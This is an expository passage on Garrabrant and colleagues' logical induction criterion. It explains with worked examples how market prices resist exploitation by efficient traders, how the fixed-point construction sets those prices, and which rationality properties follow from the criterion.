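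| 1st proof | $0.60 | 1 | 0 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| 2nd purchase | $1.20 | 1 | 1 | −$0.20 | $0.80 |
| 2nd proof | $1.20 | 2 | 0 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| 3rd purchase | $1.80 | 2 | 1 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| 3rd proof | $1.80 | 3 | 0 | $1.20 | $1.20 |

The trader's worth never falls below −$0.60, and each completed round adds $0.40. The worth therefore grows without bound, so the trader exploits the market.

Now let the nth purchase cost 1 − 2^-n dollars, so the prices are 50 cents, 75 cents, 87.5 cents and so on. The trader gains 50 cents, then 25 cents, then 12.5 cents and so on. Its total gain never reaches a dollar, so it does not exploit the market. Reinvesting the winnings does not change that. A trader that starts with a dollar and puts everything it has into each purchase doubles its money, then multiplies it by 4/3, then by 8/7 and so on, but never reaches $3.47.

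Suppose the trader instead buys more shares as the price rises. To earn a dollar in round n, it needs 2^n shares, which cost 2^n − 1 dollars. While it waits for the tenth proof, it has staked $1,023 and has only $9 of earlier winnings, so in some plausible world its worth is −$1,014. This figure falls without bound as the rounds continue, so the trader does not exploit the market, even though every purchase eventually pays off.

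Impatience has the same effect when the price stays at 60 cents. Suppose the proof of the nth theorem appears on day 2^n, and a trader buys a share in the nth theorem on day n without waiting for earlier proofs. By day 1,000 it has spent $600 and only nine proofs have appeared, so its lowest plausible worth is −$591. A patient trader can wait for each proof before buying again, which means buying on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. It exploits the market, though very slowly.

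A trader may still be able to exploit a market whose prices approach $1. If the trader's nth purchase costs 1 − 1/(n+1) dollars, its gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without bound. The trader needs more than 33,000 completed purchases to make $10, but the definition of exploitation has no time limit.

### Limited risk and unlimited profit

Without the lower bound in the definition of exploitation, every market would be exploitable. Take a sentence φ that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and let one trader buy a share of it every day while another sells one. At a price of p, the buyer gains 1 − p in worlds where φ is true, and the seller gains p in worlds where it is false. These gains add up to $1 a day, so at least one trader's total grows without limit, whatever the prices are. Both kinds of world stay plausible forever, so that trader would count as exploiting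 the market.

Mathematicians who test forecasts by betting against them impose a similar limit. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer study a game in which a player called Skeptic starts with a capital of 1 and bets at the odds a forecaster announces. Skeptic may not make bets that could take the capital below zero, and discredits the forecasts by multiplying the capital many times over. Garrabrant and colleagues let each trader go into debt, as long as the possible debt has some fixed limit.

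The trader's profit, on the other hand, has to be unlimited. A reasoner can lose money to a trader while it learns, provided the losses stay below some finite total. The criterion sets no limit on how large that total can be. If a single sure gain counted as exploitation, a reasoner would fail by pricing one theorem at 60 cents on the first day, and only a logically omniscient reasoner could pass.

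### Polynomial time

A trader with no limit on its computing time could run the market's program in advance. Putnam's construction would then defeat every computable market. For each day, one can write a sentence that is true if and only if the market prices that sentence below 50 cents that day. The trader computes the price beforehand, then buys one share if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. Either way, the trader gains at least 50 cents once the deductive process settles the sentence, and then it repeats the trade.

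The time limit prevents this only if a logical inductor takes longer to compute its prices than the traders take to compute their trades. If a program could calculate the prices in polynomial time, the same trader would exploit the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time for its convenient closure properties. For example, a polynomial-time program that calls another polynomial-time program still runs in polynomial time. The argument does not require this particular limit. They note that a stricter one, such as n² steps, would give "dumber" inductors that run faster, and they add in the shorter version of the paper that the exact notion of efficiency is not crucial.

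*Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* calls the choice of time limit for traders rather arbitrary and shows how a logical inductor for one limit can yield one for another. The construction keeps only a logical inductor's prices for days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth day kept is day 2^(2^n). It relabels these days 1, 2, 3 and so on, and thins out the deductive process in the same way. No exponential-time trader can exploit the resulting market. If one could, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original market by imitating it on the listed days, whose numbers are so large that a polynomial in them allows enough time. The converse fails, because prices on the days in between could be anything.

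Eells wanted a measure of complexity to decide which logical facts a rational person must recognise. The logical induction criterion provides one, but only relative to a convention about how much thinking can be done in a day.

### Continuous orders

Vovk and colleagues discuss an example by the statistician Philip Dawid that shows what goes wrong when bettors can react to arbitrarily small differences in price. As in Putnam's construction, each outcome contradicts the forecast. It is 1 if the forecast probability of a 1 is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A bettor who bets on 1 when the forecast is below 0.5 and on 0 otherwise wins every round. In logic, a sentence about its own price can contradict its forecast in the same way.

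If Skeptic's stake has to vary continuously with the forecast, the forecaster can keep Skeptic's capital from ever growing, whatever the outcomes. Before each forecast, Skeptic announces a continuous function S(p) that gives the stake for each possible forecast p. A positive stake backs 1 and a negative stake backs 0. If S(p) is zero for some p, the forecaster announces that p and no bet takes place. If S(p) is always positive, the forecaster announces 1, so Skeptic pays the full dollar for each share and cannot gain. If S(p) is always negative, the forecaster announces 0, and again Skeptic cannot gain. One of these cases always applies, because a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero.

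In Dawid's example, a forecaster who uses this method against a suitable mixture of continuous tests makes forecasts that approach 0.5. The forecasts still fall on the wrong side of 0.5 every time, but nobody who measures them with finite precision can detect this. Garrabrant and colleagues likewise interpret their continuity requirement to mean that a trader sees prices only to finite precision.

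This method is known as defensive forecasting. *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces it to Levin's lemma, which turns any test of randomness into forecasts that pass it. Takemura obtained a version for betting games in 2004.

Requiring continuity restricts traders only slightly. A rule such as "buy one share below 70 cents" is discontinuous, but a trader can approximate it by buying a whole share at 60 cents or less and reducing the order steadily to zero as the price rises to 70. An alternative is to let the forecaster randomise, so that bettors cannot tell on which side of a threshold the forecast will fall. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, derives the randomised method from the continuous one by smoothing the bets until they are continuous. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the prices deterministic and restrict traders to continuous strategies.

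### Plausible worlds

The criterion values a trader's shares by what they are worth in every plausible world, instead of counting a share as worth $1 once the deductive process proves its sentence and nothing until then. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process proves "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If only proved sentences counted, the trader would be down $5 forever. Both prices could then stay as they are, although the probabilities of two claims should add up to at least 1 when at least one of the claims is true.

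At the other extreme, one could value shares only in worlds consistent with everything the axioms imply. The impatient trader in the ledger, with 1,000 shares bought at 60 cents each, would then have a net worth of $400 on day 1,000, even though 991 of the theorems were still unproved. The lower bound would no longer measure risk as anyone could judge it at the time, and the criterion would again judge the reasoner by logical facts that nobody had established.

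Plausible worlds fall between these extremes and are easy to work with. For any finite list of sentences, a program can use a truth table to check which combinations of truth values are compatible with Dn.

### Traders that never collect

A trader's profit counts if it appears in any plausible world on any day, even if it disappears the next day. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* uses this to show that a market whose prices never change fails the criterion.

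The proof uses a tree of sentences that describe the possible beginnings of an endless string of bits. Level 10 contains 1,024 sentences, one for each string of ten bits, and exactly one is true. Their prices must add up to $1, since otherwise a trader could profit from the discrepancy. At least one sentence therefore costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. Each day the trader sells yesterday's shares at the unchanged price and spends the recovered dollar on the next sentence in the tree, so it never risks more than $1. When it buys the cheapest sentence on level 10, it holds at least 1,024 shares, and its net worth is at least $1,023 in some plausible world. Deeper levels raise that figure without limit.

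This means, oddly, that a constant market using a logical inductor's limiting prices from the first day would fail the test, even though the inductor itself passes while its prices are still converging to those limits.

The post concludes that the criterion is too strong and suggests two repairs. One would count a trader as exploiting the market only if the worlds in which its worth is unbounded have positive probability under a suitable measure. The other would require the trader's worth in some world to grow to infinity and stay high. In any single world, this trader is worth −$1 most of the time and only occasionally rises far above that.

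A commenter on the post sketched an argument that constant markets fail even under the requirement of lasting growth. The trader spends 2^-n dollars on the nth conjunction in the sequence φ1, "φ1 and φ2", "φ1 and φ2 and φ3", and so on. It chooses the sentences so that a share of the nth conjunction costs at most 2^-n dollars. Each purchase then buys at least one share, and the trader spends less than a dollar in total. In a world where all the sentences are true, the trader's worth goes to infinity without ever falling back.

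Under an unpublished weak criterion, a trader exploits the market only if it actually makes the money. Constant markets can satisfy this criterion. The commenter's trader suggests that "making the money" has to mean more than growing rich in a single plausible world, but when readers last asked, the people working on the criterion had not written up an exact definition. They report that the change matters less than it seems. As they recall the theorem, which may need further technical conditions, a method that satisfies either criterion for every deductive process also satisfies the other.

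### One algorithm for every deductive process

The original criterion tests a market against one particular deductive process, so somebody could tailor a market to that process. The limiting prices of a logical inductor over arithmetic are an extreme case. They assign $1 to every theorem from the first day, which no program could do without also assigning $1 to some non-theorems. Such a market can pass this weak criterion, but it has learned nothing, because its prices contained the answers from the start.

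The universal version of the criterion requires a single algorithm that, given the output so far of any deductive process, sets prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. This is closer to what one would want from a definition of good reasoning, because the algorithm has to learn from the process's output and cannot rely on knowing it in advance. Garrabrant and colleagues do not include this requirement in their definition, but their construction meets it because it works from an arbitrary deductive process.

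### Letting traders see the evidence

A deductive process has to be computable, which excludes most data from the outside world. The program that writes a trader's orders receives only the day's number, so it has to compute any output of the deductive process that it uses. It can do this for theorems, given enough time, but not for thermometer readings.

One proposed amendment also gives the program the deductive process's output up to the previous day. The program's time limit becomes a polynomial in n plus the total length of the sentences it receives. To handle a sensor that produces one bit a day, the language gains a predicate S, where S(n) is true if the nth bit is a 1. On day n, the deductive process reveals either S(n) or its negation, so traders can bet on the readings, on theorems and on combinations of the two. The proposal includes no proof of its claim that the algorithm adapts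 naturally.

With this amendment the criterion also covers Solomonoff's original problem, predicting a stream of bits that may come from an uncomputable source.

### A market that updates by Bayes' rule

The idea of producing good probabilities from a market is older than logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their results as an extension of work by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*. In that market each bettor i has a share wi of the total wealth and gives the next event a probability pi. All of them follow the Kelly rule, which means staking the fraction of one's wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of that wealth. At a price p, a bettor who thinks the event likelier than p stakes the fraction (pi − p)/(1 − p) on it, and one who thinks it less likely bets against it by a matching formula. Purchases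 and sales balance when

p = w1 × p1 + w2 × p2 + … ,

so the price is a mixture of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If the event happens, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by pi/p, and otherwise by (1 − pi)/(1 − p). This is Bayes' rule, with wealth in place of credence.

The three hypotheses from the discussion of Solomonoff induction can serve as bettors, with their prior weights as starting wealth. A share in "the first symbol is a 1" then costs 75 cents. If a 1 appears, the coin's wealth falls to 0.5 × 0.5/0.75, or a third of the total, just as its weight did.

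The loss bound also carries over. Total wealth stays constant and no bettor can end up with more than the total, so the market's total log loss exceeds bettor i's by at most ln(1/wi). Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 bettors whose beliefs never changed. Its price closely followed the observed frequency of the event, because money moved from inaccurate bettors to accurate ones.

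In this market every bet is settled before the next one begins, but a share in a mathematical conjecture may stay open for centuries, or forever if the axioms do not decide it. Its owner may also hold shares in logically related sentences. Without an outcome each round, Bayes' rule cannot be used to redistribute wealth. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore had to define a trader's worth while its bets are still open, which they did using plausible worlds. They also had to find prices that traders could not exploit by betting on many related sentences at once.

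## Showing that the criterion can be met

Demands that each look reasonable can be impossible to meet together. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen desiderata, and three of them conflict in this way. The first is that a program should be able to carry out the method. The second is that the beliefs it settles on in the long run should be logically consistent. The third, which the logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964, is that confidence in a general claim should approach certainty as the reasoner checks more and more of its instances.

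Consistency and Gaifman's demand together would make the reasoner certain, in the long run, of every true sentence of arithmetic. It would get individual sums right, then claims about all numbers that rest on those sums, then claims that rest on those, and so on. If a program produced these beliefs, we could define truth in the language of arithmetic by calling a sentence true if the program's probability for it eventually stays above 1/2. But Tarski's theorem rules out any such definition.

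Asking for less consistency does not remove the conflict. *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises a related result that Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved at a MIRI workshop in 2013. They considered a computable reasoner that has some plausible coherence properties and becomes certain of true statements of the form "for every x, …" as examples accumulate. In the limit, such a reasoner must give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short true statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that …". The twin prime conjecture has this form, since it says that beyond every number there is another pair of twin primes. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the result also means that no program can approximate an otherwise attractive probability distribution that Marcus Hutter and co-authors had proposed.

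The logical induction criterion might have failed in the same way. If traders had unlimited computing time, no computable market could meet it, and if they had unlimited credit, no market could. A single computable market that meets the actual criterion shows that it avoids both problems. It also shows that everything the criterion implies is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet only two desiderata, computability and approximate inexploitability, and derived ten others from the criterion, so the example proves that all twelve are compatible.

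### Setting prices against one known trader

Whether a trader or a market wins depends largely on which one knows the other's plan. Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, shows that for any program that always outputs a definite position, one can compute a series of prices on which every position it takes loses money. Conversely, if a program generates prices that change at every step, one can compute a trader that profits at every step. The logical induction algorithm gives the market the advantage because traders submit their strategies as formulas, so the algorithm can work out what they would order at any prices before it announces the actual ones.

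If the algorithm had only one sentence to price, it could use defensive forecasting to choose a price at which the trader cannot gain. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) finds this price by binary search, which halves the remaining interval at each step, so twenty steps locate the price to within a millionth of a dollar.

With several sentences, changing one price can change the orders for all the others. Suppose φ costs p and "not φ" costs q. A trader orders 1 − p − q shares of each, so it buys both when the prices add up to less than $1 and sells both when they add up to more. It also values φ at 70 cents, so it orders another 0.7 − p shares of φ. We cannot settle p first and q afterwards, because the order for φ depends on both.

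Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define a rule that adjusts all the prices at once. It adds to each price the number of shares the trader would order at the current prices, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The possible prices of k sentences form a k-dimensional cube, and the rule maps this cube continuously into itself because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged.

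At a fixed point, the trader can buy shares of a sentence only if the price is already $1, and sell them only if it is already $0, so it cannot make money on either trade, whatever turns out to be true. In the example, the only fixed point is 70 cents for φ and 30 cents for "not φ". The trader's two rules determine the price of "not φ" even though it had no separate estimate for that sentence.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist but doesn't provide a way to find them, and they may be irrational, while the market's prices must be rational. For instance, if a trader orders 0.5 − p² shares, the order is zero only when p is the square root of 0.5. The algorithm therefore allows a small error. On day n it searches through all lists of rational prices and takes the first at which the trader can gain at most 2^-n dollars in any world. At 70 cents this trader buys 0.01 shares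 and can gain at most 0.3 cents, which is within the limit through day 8. On day 9 the limit falls below 0.2 cents, so the search has to find a price that leaves less to gain, such as 70.7 cents.

The check takes finitely many steps, because an order involving k sentences needs testing against at most 2^k combinations of true and false. The search always ends, because the possible gain varies continuously with the prices and rational prices exist arbitrarily close to the fixed point. The trader's total gain over all days is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds $1.

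This bound holds in every world, even one where φ and "not φ" are both true. The price search therefore uses neither logic nor the deductive process.

### A sentence about its own price

Sentences that refer to their own price look like the hardest case for this method. Let χ be a sentence that is true if and only if the market prices it below 50 cents on day n. A technique of Kurt Gödel's produces such sentences in the language of arithmetic. A trader who understands χ wants to buy when the price is below 50 cents and sell when it is above. To make the order continuous in the price p, in dollars, let the trader order (0.5 − p)/0.01 shares, capped at one share bought or sold.

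| Price of χ | Shares ordered | χ is | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 cents | 1 | true | 52 cents |
| 49.5 cents | 0.5 | true | 25.25 cents |
| 49.9 cents | 0.1 | true | 5.01 cents |
| 50 cents | 0 | false | 0 |
| 50.1 cents | −0.1 | false | 5.01 cents |
| 52 cents | −1 | false | 52 cents |

The trader profits at every price except 50 cents, so the price settles there. On day 10, when the permitted gain is about a tenth of a cent, the search accepts only prices within about 0.002 cents of 50. Applying the adjustment rule repeatedly would not find this price. Starting from 48 cents, the rule adds a whole share, which moves the price to $1, then drops it to $0, and the price alternates between the two forever.

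A trader that instead buys a whole share at any price below 50 cents and sells a whole share at any other price could gain at least 50 cents whatever price the market sets. The adjustment rule moves every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to $0, so no price stays where it is. The definition of a trader excludes this case by requiring orders to change continuously with prices.

Selling χ can lose money even though χ is false at a price of exactly 50 cents. Suppose a second trader sells a tenth of a share whatever the price. The two traders' orders now cancel at 49.9 cents, where the first trader buys exactly that amount. χ is true at that price, so the seller loses about 5 cents to the buyer.

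For sentences of this kind with any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of every logical inductor converge to the threshold. They illustrate this with a friend who has a brain scanner and asks how likely you think it is that at 10 tomorrow morning you will give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent. If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability is too high for it to be true, and if you become confident that it is false, your probability is low enough to make it true. You end up so close to 80 per cent that you cannot tell whether the scanner will show a probability below it. A logical inductor's price likewise ends up so close to the threshold that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it is on.

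### Capping each trader's losses

In the last example, the buyer's 5 cents came from the other trader, and the market lost nothing. Such offsetting gains and losses make it harder to set prices against many traders at once. If one trader wins a dollar a day and another loses a dollar a day, their combined order never makes money. The price search would accept prices that allow this, even though the winner exploits the market.

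The algorithm therefore gives each trader a budget of b dollars. Before each day's trade, it calculates how much money the trader would have left in each world that is still plausible, and scales down the whole order if the order would lose more than that in any of them. Suppose the budget is $2 and two worlds are plausible. The trader is down $1.40 in the first, which leaves 60 cents, and up 50 cents in the second, which leaves $2.50. If today's order would lose 90 cents in the first world and $1 in the second, the algorithm cuts the order to two thirds of its size, so that the trader loses exactly 60 cents in the first world.

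From the next day on, this trader places no more orders, because the rule excludes any trader that would have lost its whole budget in some plausible world if its orders had stayed at full size. So the algorithm reduces a trader's order at most once before excluding the trader.

A budget of $1 does not affect the patient theorem buyer from the ledger, which is never more than 60 cents down. The impatient buyer has spent $3 by day 5, when only two proofs have appeared, so it is $1 down in the worst plausible world. The same budget stops it from trading from day 6 on.

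By definition, a trader that exploits the market can lose only a limited amount, so any sufficiently large budget leaves its orders unchanged. The budget a trader needs is not known in advance, so the algorithm tries every whole number of dollars.

The budget rule also brings the deductive process into the construction. As proofs rule out worlds, a trader's worst case may improve, and the rule may then allow the trader to place larger orders.

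### Combining all the traders

To combine all efficiently computable traders, the algorithm first lists them by pairing every program with every polynomial. In each pair, the polynomial limits how many steps the program can run on day n. If the program produces valid orders in time, the trader places them, and otherwise it does nothing that day. Every trader on the list is therefore efficiently computable, and every efficiently computable trader appears at least once. Solomonoff's mixture could not have a list like this because it has no time limit for stopping programs that may never finish.

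Garrabrant and colleagues call the combined trader a trading firm. Trader number k joins it on day k, once for each possible budget b, with its orders multiplied by 2^-(k+b). The first trader with a budget of $1 has a weight of 1/4, and the third with a budget of $2 has a weight of 1/32. These weights play a role similar to a prior's. On any day, one can compute an upper bound on what the traders could have lost so far. Budgets above that bound make no difference, so the firm's order reduces to a finite formula.

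The copy of trader k with budget b can cost the firm at most b × 2^-(k+b) dollars. For a single trader, the possible losses of all its copies add up to

2^-k × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) = 2^-k × 2.

Over all traders this comes to $2, so the firm never loses more than that in any plausible world.

On each day n, the complete algorithm builds the firm's order from the earlier prices, then searches for prices at which that order can gain at most 2^-n dollars. Any sentence that does not appear in the order gets a price of zero, so even "1 + 1 = 2" has a price of zero until some trader in the firm trades it.

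The firm's daily gains add up to at most $1, so it cannot exploit the market. Suppose some efficiently computable trader could. That trader is on the list, and one of its budgets is large enough never to interfere with its trades. The firm skips the trades from before the trader joins, but these change the trader's total by only a finite amount. The firm receives a fixed fraction of the trader's winnings and loses at most $2 on everyone else, so if the trader's winnings grew without limit, the firm's would too. The firm's winnings do not grow without limit, so no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

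These bounds also limit what each trader can win. The third trader with a budget of $2 contributes 1/32 of its worth to the firm. If it were worth more than $96, it would contribute more than $3. Since the firm can lose at most $2 elsewhere, it would then be more than $1 ahead, which the prices rule out. In general, the kth trader with a budget of $b can win at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars after joining, provided its budget never restricts its trades. If the patient theorem buyer is third on the list and has a budget of $1, it can win at most $48, so the market could continue to price unproved theorems at 60 cents for at most 120 more of the buyer's purchases.

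If the same trader is number 100, the limit is about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars. The proof works with any finite limit, and it gives little information about how soon the prices improve.

### The cost of the algorithm

The construction proves that a program can compute a logical inductor, but nobody could run this program for long. If traders trade on just ten sentences and the algorithm considers only prices in whole cents, there are about 10^20 possible price lists, and the algorithm may have to check each against 1,024 combinations of true and false. At a billion lists a second, checking them all would take about 3,500 years. Perdomo and Recht's binary search does not solve this problem, because it works on one price at a time.

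The algorithm also has to work with more and more traders and smaller and smaller tolerances. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time abysmal. They give no formula for it because it depends heavily on the order in which the program lists traders and rational prices, and the proof works for any order.

The criterion itself requires some of this computation, however well the search is programmed, because a logical inductor over arithmetic has to be slower than the traders it faces. The rest comes from this particular construction, which Garrabrant and colleagues designed for theoretical clarity rather than efficiency.

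Garrabrant and colleagues state that logical inductors are not meant for practical use and are best compared to Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff's scheme of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in statistics and machine learning, and they hope that their market will suggest similar methods for logical uncertainty. They also suggest that theorists could already use logical inductors in place of the logically omniscient reasoners that game theory and economics usually assume, and neither use requires running the full algorithm.

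The proof also hardly depends on which traders are in the firm, as long as a program can list them, their orders are continuous and the algorithm can cap their losses. In slides about the result, Garrabrant and colleagues say that the fixed-point theorem allows an algorithm to satisfy "a fairly arbitrary set" of inexploitability conditions. Someone who wanted to define good reasoning in another field could replace the list of traders and keep most of the proof.

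For the same reason, the existence proof is little reason to prefer this criterion to others. A criterion with a poorly chosen set of traders would be just as easy to satisfy, and it might require very little. Perdomo and Recht give an example of a weak test, which requires only that a forecaster's average prediction match the average outcome. Their method passes it by always predicting that the next bit will be the same as the last one. If the bits alternate, starting with 1, and the first prediction is 0, every prediction is completely certain and wrong, but after T predictions their average is within 1/T of the average outcome.

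## Deriving what follows, and comparing it with dominance

The case for the logical induction criterion depends on what follows from it, which we can judge using the seventeen desiderata that Garrabrant and colleagues collected.

### The seventeen desiderata

| Desideratum | What a good reasoner should do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computable approximability | Use a method that a program can carry out | Built in |
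| Approximate inexploitability | Avoid Dutch books in practice | Built in |
| Coherence in the limit | Approach logically consistent beliefs | Follows |
| Approximate coherence | Respect logical relations between claims before anyone settles the claims | Follows |
| Learning of statistical patterns | Judge an unknown claim by how often similar claims are true | Follows |
| Calibration | Be right about 80 per cent of the time when 80 per cent sure | Follows, with exceptions |
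| Non-dogmatism | Avoid certainty without proof | Follows in the limit |
| Uniform non-dogmatism | Give some probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list | Follows in the limit |
| Universal inductivity | Dominate the universal semimeasure, given enough time | Follows in the limit |
| Approximate Bayesianism | Have conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' rule | Follows |
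| Introspection | Know what it believes | Follows |
| Self-trust | Expect its later beliefs to be more accurate | Follows |
| Gaifman inductivity | Approach certainty in a general claim as it checks all the instances | Fails |
| Efficiency | Run fast enough for practical use | Fails |
| Decision rationality | Direct its thinking to the questions that matter for a decision | Fails |
| Counterpossible questions | Answer sensibly when asked what would follow from a mathematical falsehood | Unclear |
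| Use of old evidence | Credit a new theory for explaining facts already known | Unclear |

Ten of these properties follow from a condition that mentions none of them. Probability theory gets some of its support in the same way, since many attractive rules follow from the ban on Dutch books.

The score is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Most of the desiderata began as intuitions, and Garrabrant and colleagues had to choose a precise version of each before they could prove anything. They accept that there is ample room to disagree about how well their algorithm achieves some of the desiderata, especially where a property holds only in the long run. The theorems show that a market that meets the criterion has the ten properties, but a reasoner might have many of those properties without meeting the criterion. In their slides, Garrabrant and colleagues list the axioms of probability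 as the minimal conditions behind classical probability theory, but for logical uncertainty they put question marks.

### Prices that never settle

Each derivation describes an efficiently computable trader who would exploit a market that lacked the property in question. No such trader can exploit a market that meets the criterion, so every market that meets it must have the property.

The simplest case is convergence, the theorem that the price of every sentence approaches a limit. If the price of φ had no limit, it would infinitely often fall below some level, say 40 cents, and then rise above a higher one, say 60 cents. A trader who repeatedly bought a share below 40 cents and sold it above 60 would earn at least 20 cents each time.

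This trader needs two adjustments. Its orders must vary continuously with the price, so it starts buying when the price falls below 45 cents and finishes by 40, and it starts selling when the price rises above 55 and finishes by 60. It must also limit its possible losses, so it never holds more than one share.

It pays at most 45 cents a share and receives at least 55. If it has bought and sold a total of S shares, counting purchases and sales together, its cash is at least

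0.05 × S − 0.50 dollars.

The price keeps swinging, so S grows without limit while the trader never risks more than 50 cents. The trader therefore exploits the market, which contradicts the criterion.

The profit is in cash, so it doesn't depend on whether φ is true or whether anyone ever finds out. No one needs to know in advance that 40 and 60 are the right levels, because the criterion rules out exploitation by every efficiently computable trader, including the one whose program happens to contain those numbers.

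We can use similar traders to show that the limiting prices, P∞, obey the laws of probability. Suppose φ and ψ cannot both be true, and their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents while "φ or ψ" settles at 75. Once the deductive process has established that φ and ψ exclude each other, a trader can sell "φ or ψ" and buy the other two every day. The payoffs cancel in every plausible world, and the trader keeps 5 cents each time. In the limit, theorems cost $1, refutable sentences cost $0, and the prices of undecided sentences form a consistent probability distribution.

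Good behaviour in the limit is fairly easy to obtain. A reasoner could give every sentence probability 0 until a proof appears and then switch to 1. It would eventually be right about every theorem, but it would be useless before the proof appeared. Garrabrant and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm by Abram Demski, from 2012, is coherent in the limit. They regard the timing of a logical inductor's beliefs as its main attraction.

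### Believing theorems before their proofs appear

Suppose a program can write out a sequence of sentences φ1, φ2, φ3, ... in polynomial time, and all of them are theorems. Provability induction is the property that Pn(φn), the price of the nth sentence on day n, approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs take to appear.

Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms do not prove that it always does. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, and running the program to the end proves it. The proof might arrive on day 2^n or much later, but a logical inductor still comes to give the nth sentence a price near $1 by day n.

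The trader used to prove this theorem is essentially the patient buyer from the ledger. It must detect when a proof has appeared, but a polynomial time limit may not allow it to run the deductive process up to the current day. So on day n it uses a limited number of steps to check old results, and treats a share as unsettled until a check has finished. It may detect a proof late, but it never counts one that has not appeared.

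Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received results without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. In their comparison, Hardy verifies enough of the early results to start trusting later ones that he cannot prove.

A logical inductor also learns how claims are related, even when it cannot tell which are true. In the example, the prices of "the program outputs 0", "outputs 1" and "outputs 2" on input n come to add up to about $1 by day n. If exactly three sentences in each of a series of groups of seven are true, the seven prices come to add up to about $3. The same holds for any linear relation between truth values that a program can generate in polynomial time. The price search uses no logic, so the prices come to follow these relations only because traders would profit if they did not. In their slides, Garrabrant and colleagues list built-in coherence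 among the things that turned out to be less necessary than one might think.

### Falling back on frequencies

Savage wanted a reasoner to give a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a remote digit of π is a 7. The criterion yields this answer if such claims are pseudorandom with frequency 10 per cent. A series of provable or refutable sentences φn is pseudorandom with frequency p if a fraction p of them is true in the long run, and no efficient rule can select an infinite part of the series with a different frequency. The rule may use the market's prices, provided it responds to them continuously. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pn(φn) then approaches p.

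Suppose the nth sentence is the claim that the digit of π at a certain position is a 7, and the positions grow so fast that nobody can compute the digits in time. If no efficient rule can pick out positions where 7s are unusually common or rare, the price approaches 10 cents. If the price kept returning to 7 cents, a trader could buy at those moments. A thousand shares would cost $70 and pay about $100. As in the earlier proofs, the trader would have to limit how many bets it had open at once. Provability induction is the special case in which every sentence is true, so p is 1.

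The theorem gives a reason for Savage's 10 per cent, although it does not prove that the digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense. When nothing better than the frequency is available, anyone who departs from 10 per cent indefinitely can lose an unlimited amount to a simple betting rule.

Calibration is harder to guarantee. Suppose one sentence depends on whether a remote digit of π is even, the next ten all depend on a second digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should give each sentence 50 per cent. But if the group of 1,000 is true, at least 90 per cent of the sentences so far are true, and if the next group of 10,000 is false, at least 90 per cent are then false. The reasoner therefore looks badly calibrated on most days, even though it has made no mistake.

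The theorem therefore covers sentences priced near, say, 80 cents only if the proportion of them that are true settles down. In that case, the proportion settles at about 80 per cent. If it never settles, it still returns to about 80 per cent infinitely often. Garrabrant and colleagues use a broader definition of pseudorandomness to show that the price approaches 50 cents even in the example of the growing groups, assuming the digits are hard to predict.

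### Non-dogmatism

A reasoner who updates by Bayes' rule can never move away from a probability of 0 or 1. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised reserving those values for logical truths and falsehoods, a rule he named after Oliver Cromwell. A logical inductor may violate this rule on any particular day, because changing its prices on finitely many days does not affect whether it meets the criterion. In the limit, however, it must follow the rule, with P∞(φ) above 0 if the axioms do not refute φ and below 1 if they do not prove φ.

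If the price of a sentence that the axioms leave undecided sank towards zero, a trader with one dollar could spend up to 50 cents on a share when the price fell below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on another when it fell below 25, and so on. The trader would never spend more than its dollar, but the number of shares it held would grow without limit. There is always some plausible world in which the sentence is true, and in that world each share is worth $1.

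This trader never collects anything, because nobody ever settles the sentence. The proof therefore depends on counting a trader's worth in any plausible world. This same feature of the criterion rules out constant markets, and some readers found it too strong.

A stronger version covers whole theories. The usual axioms of set theory form an infinite list, and if a reasoner independently gave each a probability of 1/2, the probability that all of them hold would be zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in the limit, if a program can list some sentences and they are jointly consistent with the axioms, then P∞ gives a positive probability to all of them being true.

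### Trusting later beliefs

Another theorem is that the price of φn on day n comes to match the price the market expects φn to have on a chosen later day. Intuitively, if a conjecture cost 30 cents and the market expected it to cost 40 cents next month, a trader could buy now and sell then.

Self-trust goes further. Stated roughly,

Pnow(φ, given that Plater(φ) > p) ≥ p.

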